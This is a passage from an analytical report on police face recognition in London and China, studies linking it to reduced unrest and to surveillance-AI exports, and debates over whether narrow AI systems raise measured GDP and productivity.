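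She also points out that in 2025 police stopped 925 people after alerts and took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Few of the 925 were misidentified, since the Met counted only 12 false alerts that year. Most were people the Met had put on its watchlist but had no reason to arrest once it stopped them. Stopping them could be useful supervision or harassment, depending on why they were on the list.

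In reply, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* cites more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, nearly a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. It also cites support from about 80% of Londoners, which rose to 85% when a survey asked about purposes such as finding serious and violent criminals. The Met had not asked Parliament for a specific law, and Rowley warned against over-regulation.

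Parliament may soon pass a law on police use of face recognition. On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law that would let police use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also promises compulsory independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It repeats the figure of a 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon, again without a comparison area, and mentions £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

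William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plans on 17 November, when the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also listed what the plans left open, including who would decide whether a given use of the technology is effective. Eight days later the Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies, including live face recognition, are delivering the intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

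## Face recognition and the control of protest in China

The Croydon figures had no comparison area. Economists studying China could compare hundreds of places, although they measured political unrest instead of crime. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local officials buy face recognition after unrest, whether it then reduces unrest, and whether the companies that supply it go on to write more software for other customers. If all three are true, an authoritarian government and its AI industry can strengthen each other.

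### Contracts after unrest

The researchers measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news articles around the world. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they matched the suppliers in almost 3 million government contracts with a list of 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of the matching contracts. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

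The study covers 344 prefectures, each usually a city and the surrounding countryside. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation; the average was 2.4), its security agencies signed about 0.7 more face recognition contracts in the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations; the average was 1.7). Because most of the unrest was concentrated in a few places and quarters, this estimate describes the response to serious unrest better than the response to a single demonstration. Contracts were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which is consistent with officials reacting to it.

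Protests and police purchases of face recognition could still rise together for another reason. A town whose economy is changing fast might have both more protests and a police force with more to spend. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrumental variable, a method Frey and Llanos-Paredes also used in their study of translators. A thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city while equally angry people march in another. If police in the second city then buy more face recognition, the difference can be traced to the weather's effect on protest rather than to the local economy.

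The researchers started with 18 weather measurements and used a program to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, presumably because on most days there is no planned protest for a storm to prevent.

With this method, the estimated response rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is fairly strong, but the higher figures probably overstate the effect. Storms could also affect purchases by damaging the local economy, though adjusting for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result.

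### Less unrest when the weather favoured it

Police buy the most face recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing places that have a lot of the technology with places that have little can't show whether it reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at how strongly unrest responded to weather favourable to it. Their estimate implies that if such weather brings 20 extra events to a prefecture with an average stock of police face recognition contracts, it brings about 15 to one whose stock is a standard deviation larger.

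They repeated the calculation for other purchases:

| Stock larger by one standard deviation | Reduction in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Face recognition bought by security agencies | 25% to 29% |
| The same, combined with high-resolution cameras | 62% to 70% |
| Cameras alone | No clear effect |
| AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | About 5%, not statistically significant |

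The study's main result on protest, in the first row, is imprecise. With all the adjustments for local conditions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 54%, calculated from the published standard error.

Averaged over all weather, the same equations imply that a prefecture with the larger stock had only about 2% to 6% fewer unrest events, not a quarter fewer. That average probably understates the effect, since officials buy more where they expect trouble, but it is a reason to be wary of headlines such as IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*. Beraja and colleagues themselves write that they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

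### Software, cameras or fear

Police rarely buy face recognition on its own. After unrest, their purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.43 standard deviations, twice the rise in face recognition purchases. The best evidence that the software matters is that cameras alone had no clear effect. However, the combined stock of cameras and software was associated with more unrest in average weather, even though it weakened the effect of weather favourable to protest. Officials may have bought both where they expected the most trouble.

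If cameras and the software have an effect only when used together, removing either would remove the whole effect. The whole effect could then be credited to either one, so there is no good way to say what percentage is due to machine learning.

Extra police officers don't seem to explain the result. Police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying face recognition, and more of the recruits went to desk jobs. Adjusting for past hiring left the estimate almost unchanged. But the fall in hiring makes it harder to tell what would have happened without the software, because these forces might have hired more patrol officers, who would have prevented some of the same protests.

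Other police tools are harder to rule out, because a force that buys face recognition may also buy equipment for tracking phones or monitoring social media, and recruit more informants. The last row of the table suggests that well-equipped local governments don't have less unrest in general, but it can't separate face recognition from other police purchases. The comparison is also not decisive, because the gap between the first and last rows is only about 1.5 to 1.7 times its standard error, if we treat the two estimates as independent.

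The researchers also identified contracts by supplier, including companies such as Hikvision that make hardware as well as software, so some of the contracts they count as face recognition may be for other equipment.

About a quarter of the events counted as unrest were protests, 30% were demands, such as calls for material aid or a change of policy, and 45% were threats, such as a threat to boycott something. All of them come from news reports. If officials who bought face recognition also became better at keeping incidents out of the news, the database would show less unrest even if just as much took place. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, but witnesses who fear cameras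 may be less willing to talk to reporters.

Fear could also reduce the protests themselves. Local governments appear to use face recognition to identify newcomers at a protest, track people they consider suspicious, and deter others from joining. Identification and tracking require software that works, but a well-publicised system that matched faces badly could still deter people who believed it worked. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing prefectures that bought accurate software with prefectures that bought poor software at a similar price and with similar publicity.

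*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that fear also makes AI less useful to autocrats. Frightened people hide what they think, so the systems learn from evasive and censored behaviour. The essay adds that accusing innocent people harms autocrats politically. The point about hidden opinions applies better to software that predicts who will become a dissident than to face recognition, which can identify people even if they pretend to support the government.

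The study is therefore reasonable evidence that police surveillance with face recognition can suppress some unrest, but much weaker evidence that the effect comes from the accuracy of a learned system.

### What the suppliers did next

Companies that won a police contract after local unrest registered about ten more software products over the next two years, a rise of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops. Beraja and colleagues think access to government data is one reason. A company can use footage from street cameras to improve an algorithm, then use what it has learned in a product for retailers.

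Winning any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared these suppliers with others whose first contract came from a hospital, school or other public body in a place with similar unrest. The police suppliers produced about 9.8 more products, including 5.5 commercial ones. Adjusting for the size of the company and the contract reduced these differences to 4.0 and 2.0, and they were no longer statistically significant. The researchers consider this adjustment too strict, because a contract helps a company partly through the money it brings. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, the adjusted differences were similar in size and statistically significant.

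The split between government and commercial products is rough, because a neural network sorted them by intended customer with a median accuracy of 72%. A count of products also doesn't measure how useful they were. Police contracts in places with little unrest led to nearly as much commercial software as those in places with more, so the increase seems to come from working for the police in general rather than from suppressing protest.

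Suppliers with police contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than suppliers to other public bodies. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that only 1% of companies with police contracts exported. The regression gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, which may explain the difference.

### Who buys the technology abroad

The same four economists later studied the export trade. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country, for the 100 largest economies:

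| Supplier | Established democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Established democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI overall as autocracies and weak democracies. The paper finds that the latter are "more likely" to import it only relative to their income and to their purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots. Relative to other advanced technology, they were about 22 percentage points more likely than established democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, while American exports showed no such difference.

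Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to sign a Chinese deal in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. The lower estimate isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and the higher ones only just are. The researchers found no such pattern for established democracies or for imports from the United States.

Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more face recognition technology from China in years of high unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments seeking more political control both import the technology and weaken elections; they do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. They found a similar, though less certain, decline among buyers of American systems. Of 21 countries with above-median imports from China during high unrest, one became a consolidated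 democracy, compared with five of 23 with lower imports. A gap at least that wide in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

The data on the deals come largely from company announcements and news reports. American companies may be less willing to publicise sales to autocrats, but the results were similar when the United States was left out. The data include prices for only about 5% of the deals. Not every deal is evidence of political repression. One example is the German company Bosch's supply of security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong and Macao.

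### The 2025 rules

China tightened its rules on face recognition after the period these studies cover. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations must now explain why they use face recognition and assess the risks to people's privacy. They must normally keep the data on the device unless the person separately agrees to its transfer, and they can't make a face check the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Any organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities.

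The police can avoid most of these limits. The duties to notify people and keep data on the device do not apply where other laws or regulations provide otherwise, and national regulations can override the right to an alternative. Organisations may install face recognition in public places when it is necessary for public security. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules jointly with the internet regulator, and the police help to enforce them.

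Separate rules, the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), have governed the cameras since 1 April 2025. Under them, local governments build and pay for cameras on main roads and squares, and blocking a camera's view is an offence. Whoever runs a public security system must tell the police where its cameras are and keep the footage for at least 30 days. State bodies can retrieve footage for law enforcement and emergencies, within their legal powers and only as far as their duties require. Operators must record who looked at the footage and why. These records could expose abuse if someone independent checked them. Anyone may report misconduct, but the regulations leave supervision of the police to their own internal controls and superiors.

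Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* reports that the government was restricting private companies' use of face recognition while preparing its own national digital identity system. The new rules offer protesters little protection from the police, though they may well protect shoppers from stores that scan their faces without asking.

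They also exempt research and the training of algorithms, so suppliers can keep using faces to improve their software. This is probably one way police contracts help suppliers commercially.

### Harms that sales and surveys miss

Suppose workers in a factory town plan to protest over unpaid wages, but stay at home because the police could recognise them. They lose the chance to pressure their employer and may never get the money. Officials in the capital may not learn that the local government has ignored the problem. If this happens in many towns, the harm is large even though no camera has made an error, and more accurate software could make it worse.

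Preventing a riot can save lives, but the study counts violent threats and peaceful demands together, so it can't show how much of the reduction in unrest was harmful. Its main analysis also leaves out some of the most intensive surveillance, because it excludes contracts signed by provincial governments. These make up nearly 40% of the security agencies' face recognition contracts in the heavily monitored region of Xinjiang.

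Sales figures don't measure this harm. A police contract worth 10 million yuan adds the same amount to a supplier's revenue whether officers use the system to find lost children or to follow protest organisers. If the company then sells more software to shops, its revenue will rise further.

Asking users how much money they would accept to give the system up, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for Facebook, would not help either. The users are the police, who might value it highly because it suppresses protest. As with TikTok, the survey would miss losses to people who don't use the system, and here nearly all the losses may fall on them. Even if the survey included the people being watched, those with the most to lose might be afraid to answer honestly.

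## Whether the effects appear in national output and productivity

Economists measure a country's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), which leaves out most of what these systems do for people at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues define GDP as the money value of all final goods that households, businesses and government buy. Goods that a business uses up in making something else are not final. A baker's flour, for example, isn't counted separately because the price of the bread already includes it.

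A Google search or a translated menu costs the user nothing, so it adds nothing to GDP directly. The adverts that pay for the search are a business cost, so GDP doesn't count them separately from the goods they help sell. If a shop spends $3 on adverts to sell a $100 jacket, GDP includes $100, not $103.

Free services can still raise measured output when businesses use them. An exporter who translates a brochure with a free app instead of hiring a translator produces the same goods with fewer hours of work. Paid services count towards GDP only at their price. If Netflix recommends better films for the same monthly fee, GDP stays the same unless more people subscribe. Statisticians value many government services at what they cost to provide, so a police force's spending on face recognition adds about the same to GDP whether or not crime falls.

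GDP can even fall when people become better off. Brynjolfsson (2025), in *GDP-B*, gives the example of photography. Sales of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023 because people now take pictures with their phones. A traveller who uses a free translation app instead of buying a $10 phrasebook also reduces GDP slightly.

### Slow growth while the systems spread

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. Its growth rate largely determines how fast living standards can rise. If productivity grows 2.8% a year, an hour's work produces 32% more after a decade, compared with 14% more at 1.3% a year.

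Those were the American averages for 1995–2004 and for 2005 to late 2015, according to Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. Growth also slowed in all of the 30 countries for which he could make the comparison except Spain. On average it fell from 2.6% to 1.4% a year.

Productivity growth slowed around 2005, before most people had a smartphone or a neural translator, so the systems in this report can't have started the slowdown. The puzzle is why growth stayed low through the 2010s, when billions of people began using these systems.

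### Did the statistics miss the gains?

One possible explanation is that life improved as fast as before, but more of the improvement came from free services that GDP leaves out. To test this mismeasurement explanation, Syverson first calculated how much output would have to be missing. Growth across the whole economy had slowed by about 0.32 percentage points a quarter. Compounded over 43 quarters, output would have been 15% higher without the slowdown, a gap of $2.7 trillion a year or $8,400 per person. In the published version of 2017, he put the annual gap at $3 trillion or more.

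He then compared the gap with estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet. Those based on what households pay for broadband ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion a year when he updated them to 2015. Syverson got a much higher estimate by valuing people's time. He priced every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage, added income, and assumed that the internet was worth 3% of the total. Even then, the increase since 2004 was $842 billion, less than a third of the gap.

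The later survey valuation of $17,530 a year for search engines is more than twice the missing $8,400, but it doesn't by itself reverse his conclusion. It is an estimate of everything people get from search, and many already had a search engine in 2004. Only the increase in value since then could help to explain a slowdown. GDP has never included consumer surplus, whether from search engines or refrigerators, so a large surplus today doesn't mean that the statistics have become worse.

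Syverson also checked whether growth had slowed more in countries where more households had broadband, as would be expected if the statistics were missing gains from free online services. He found no relationship, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out an extra slowdown of a third of a percentage point a year in a country with 20 percentage points more broadband access.

His comparison with the digital industries is harder to rebut. The output of American computer makers, software publishers, telecoms firms, media companies and similar businesses grew by 64% after inflation between 2004 and 2015. For their products to account for all the missing output, their true output would have had to grow almost fivefold. Mismeasurement may well explain some of the slowdown, but it is very unlikely to explain most of it.

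### Delay while firms reorganise

A second explanation is that new technology raises productivity only after firms have changed how they work. Suppose a wholesaler's 100 employees produce output worth $10 million a year, and the firm moves five of them to redesigning how it handles orders. Output falls to $9.5 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The statistics count the five employees' work as a cost, although that work creates something of lasting value. If the new system later raises output to $11 million, productivity ends up 10% higher than at the start. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and rise the "productivity J-curve".

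Electrification is a precedent. Syverson says in the American Economic Association's *Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (2017) that it brought two decades of slow growth, then a decade of faster growth, another slowdown and a second period of faster growth. The historian Paul David theorized that people first replace the old technology with the new one, and only later work out what else they can do with it.

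Delay explains missing gains in national output better for technologies that require a firm to reorganise than for most of the systems in this report, which don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that eBay could add its translation system without reorganising, and exports through the site rose within months. Netflix can install a new recommender without its subscribers doing anything, and a phone's owner learns to unlock it with her face in a minute. If these systems had large effects on national output, much of the gain should have appeared quickly.

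Translation may be a partial exception. A company that can now write to customers in thirty languages might eventually design different products or open different offices. But a theory that allows the gains to arrive at any time is hard to test, because if productivity rises twenty years after a technology appears, many other things will have changed too.

### Small gains, and the eBay example

The gains may also be small. The economist Robert Gordon regards the fast growth of 1995–2004 as a one-off, and he and Brynjolfsson have a $400 bet on how much productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo point out that automation can replace workers without saving much. Suppose a company used to pay a translator $100 for a document, and now pays a post-editor $60 and uses $35 worth of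 software, computing and managers' time. The translator has lost $40 of work, but the company saves only $5.

A technology's effect on the whole economy is roughly the share of spending it affects multiplied by the saving on that spending. For a narrow system, the share is usually tiny. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimated that machine translation prevented about 28,000 American translating jobs. At the typical salary of $57,090, that work would have cost $1.6 billion a year. Even if software did all of it free of charge, the saving would be less than a hundredth of 1% of American GDP, although the loss to the profession was large. (This leaves out the value of texts that nobody would have paid a person to translate.)

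eBay's translation system gives a similar result. More than $14 billion of trade between countries passed through the site in 2014. Suppose that better translation had raised all of it by 17.5%, the headline estimate for American exports to Latin America:

$14 billion × 0.175 = $2.45 billion

The gain would equal about 0.1% of American exports of goods and services that year, which were worth more than $2 trillion. It would equal 0.014% of American GDP, which was running at $18.06 trillion a year in late 2015. Productivity rises by that much in four days, even at the slow growth rate of 1.3% a year.

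These figures are deliberately high. The $14 billion covers trade among more than 200 countries, and eBay changed the translation for only some of them. The dollar value of sales rose by less than 17.5%. Part of the price of a jacket, for example, may go to a factory in a third country, and some of the extra sales probably replaced sales elsewhere. So an effect can be very important to eBay's sellers but impossible to detect in national statistics.

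*Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) also gives a fourth explanation, that the benefits of a technology may be real but go to a few firms, while others waste effort trying to capture or guard them. Targeted advertising fits this explanation when shops spend money only to take customers from each other.

These explanations are compatible. For narrow systems, the most important one seems to be that the gains in measured output are small, because the calculated effect is small even under generous assumptions. Mismeasurement comes second, since much of what people get from search and translation never had a price.

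### Adding free services to output

In *GDP-B* (the B stands for benefits), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues propose counting some of what GDP misses by estimating what a free service is worth to its users and adding that to national income. They combined their 2016 and 2017 experiments on Facebook and found that the median user wanted $42.17 to give it up for a month, or about $506 a year. Multiplying this by 202 million American users gives $102 billion, which raises national income in 2017 from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion.

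Since Facebook did not exist in 2003, the whole amount counts as growth. With it included, the economy grew by 29.50% after inflation between 2003 and 2017, compared with 28.82% in the official figures, a difference of about 0.05 percentage points a year.

That method does not adjust prices for the arrival of something new. A second method does, by treating Facebook as if it had existed in 2003 at a price so high that nobody bought it. The higher this imaginary price, the more people gained when the service arrived free of charge. The researchers prefer a price of $2,152 a year, but they also tried others:

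| Price assumed for 2003 | Growth per year, 2003–2017 |
|---|---|
| Facebook left out | 1.83% |
| $780 | 1.84% |
| $2,152 | 1.91% |
| $8,126 | 2.20% |

Facebook's estimated contribution therefore ranges from almost nothing to more than a third of a percentage point a year, depending on the price used, which nobody actually paid. (The published figure of 0.11 points for the middle case divides the total gain by 14 years without compounding.) The highest price comes from using all the data, including responses to an offer of $1,000 to give up Facebook for a month, which more than a fifth of participants refused. The researchers left this offer and the lowest one out of their preferred estimate because a few careless answers at the extremes can change the result.

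Their published range of 0.05 to 0.11 points is between 3% and 7% of the American slowdown of 1.5 points a year. They also estimate that improvements in smartphones add about 0.63 points a year, which would be a sizeable share of the slowdown if correct. But that estimate depends on how much money people in a Dutch university laboratory wanted for giving up their phone's camera for a month, and probably few of them were considering its face detection.

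One objection to GDP-B is that the national accounts already include free services, because advertising pays for them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues answer that advertisers pay for views, not for how much each viewer enjoys the service, and that sites such as Wikipedia carry no adverts. Another objection is that users give up their data and attention in exchange for these services. The reply is that people who dislike the adverts will ask for less money to leave, so the valuations already allow for this. That is fair, but only for drawbacks that users know about.

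A harder objection to answer is that older inventions would need the same treatment. Radio and television were also free to many households, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no valuations from when those services began. Adding Facebook's value to growth after 2003 without adding television's to growth in the 1950s would make recent growth look better by comparison than it was. GDP-B could be a useful measure from now on, but it can't show whether the slowdown was real.

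Surveys have grown since the Facebook experiments. Brynjolfsson describes one of 40,000 people in 13 countries, run with Meta, that valued ten digital services at $2.5 trillion. The team measured the value of Facebook with real payments, then asked people to rank it against the other nine services. They used the Facebook figure to convert the rankings into dollars, so any error in it affects all ten values. In preliminary results from a separate American survey, 24 kinds of digital service were worth $900 a month per person, about 18% of average income. The calculation allows for people switching between two map apps, but not from social media to news sites, so losing all the services at once could be worse than the total suggests.

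Brynjolfsson also acknowledges that fewer people answer surveys than before, that some take them almost professionally, and that some have a language model answer for them. He cites an estimate that a lack of self-control causes 31% of social media use, which makes it doubtful that every dollar people ask for to give up a service represents a benefit. The experiment with students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok is a more serious challenge, because the true total benefit in that case may be negative.

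These valuations, like those for search engines, cover the whole service and not just its machine learning, so they don't show how much of Facebook's $102 billion comes from ranking the feed.

### The record up to 2026

American productivity has grown faster this decade. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it expresses growth in that quarter alone as a yearly rate. Quarterly rates vary widely, and the rate for the same quarter of 2025 was 5.2%.

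The recent pickup in US productivity growth may not be a delayed payoff from the older systems, even though it seems to have begun before general assistants spread. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI, whose own effect on national productivity appears small so far. Those causes need not include machine learning of any kind. Federal Reserve researchers attribute much of the improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour, as reported in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026).

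The improvement is also too large to be explained by the effects measured so far. Even in an economy the size of America's in 2015, raising annual growth from 1.3% to 2.2% means adding about $160 billion of extra output every year, more than sixty times the generous estimate for eBay.

Industry figures provide little evidence that older AI systems raised national productivity. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that a small set of industries produced most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that used more AI grew faster, but this explains little of the national change. Syverson (2026) also finds that sectors with more AI contributed more to the acceleration in productivity, though he is unsure whether the link is due to chance. His measure is the share of companies, weighted by employment, that have adopted AI, so it doesn't distinguish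 a shop's old recommender from a chatbot its staff began using last year.

The most suggestive evidence also doesn't separate the effects of search ranking and recommendation from those of general models. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. The sector includes companies that run search engines and streaming services, but also software publishers whose programmers now use general models every day. Highfill and Samuels's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) notes that the American national accounts have no line for AI, let alone one for each kind.

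Economists disagree about how much even AI as a whole has raised productivity. In *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Yicai, former White House adviser Jason Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or about one twenty-eighth of the roughly 14% growth in productivity over that period. He expects further gains, because he thinks perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well, while some others are still in the downward part of the J-curve, having hired people to work out how to apply it. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, said in the same article that he saw no AI miracle. By his calculation, the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from getting more out of the same workers and equipment, and productivity on that measure was falling in 2026. He spoke in July, before the stronger third quarter.

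Forecasts for newer AI also vary widely. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two from 2024, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula, but different assumptions lead them to very different results. A general model could affect many more kinds of work than a translator or a recommender, so there is far more room for disagreement about how much of the economy it will affect.

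General models also now do some of the older systems' work. Translation agencies use both kinds of system, and Google puts a Gemini summary above links ranked by its older software. If an exporter now finds a foreign customer more quickly, the ranking, the summary or the translation may have saved the time, but productivity figures show only that the firm sold more per hour.
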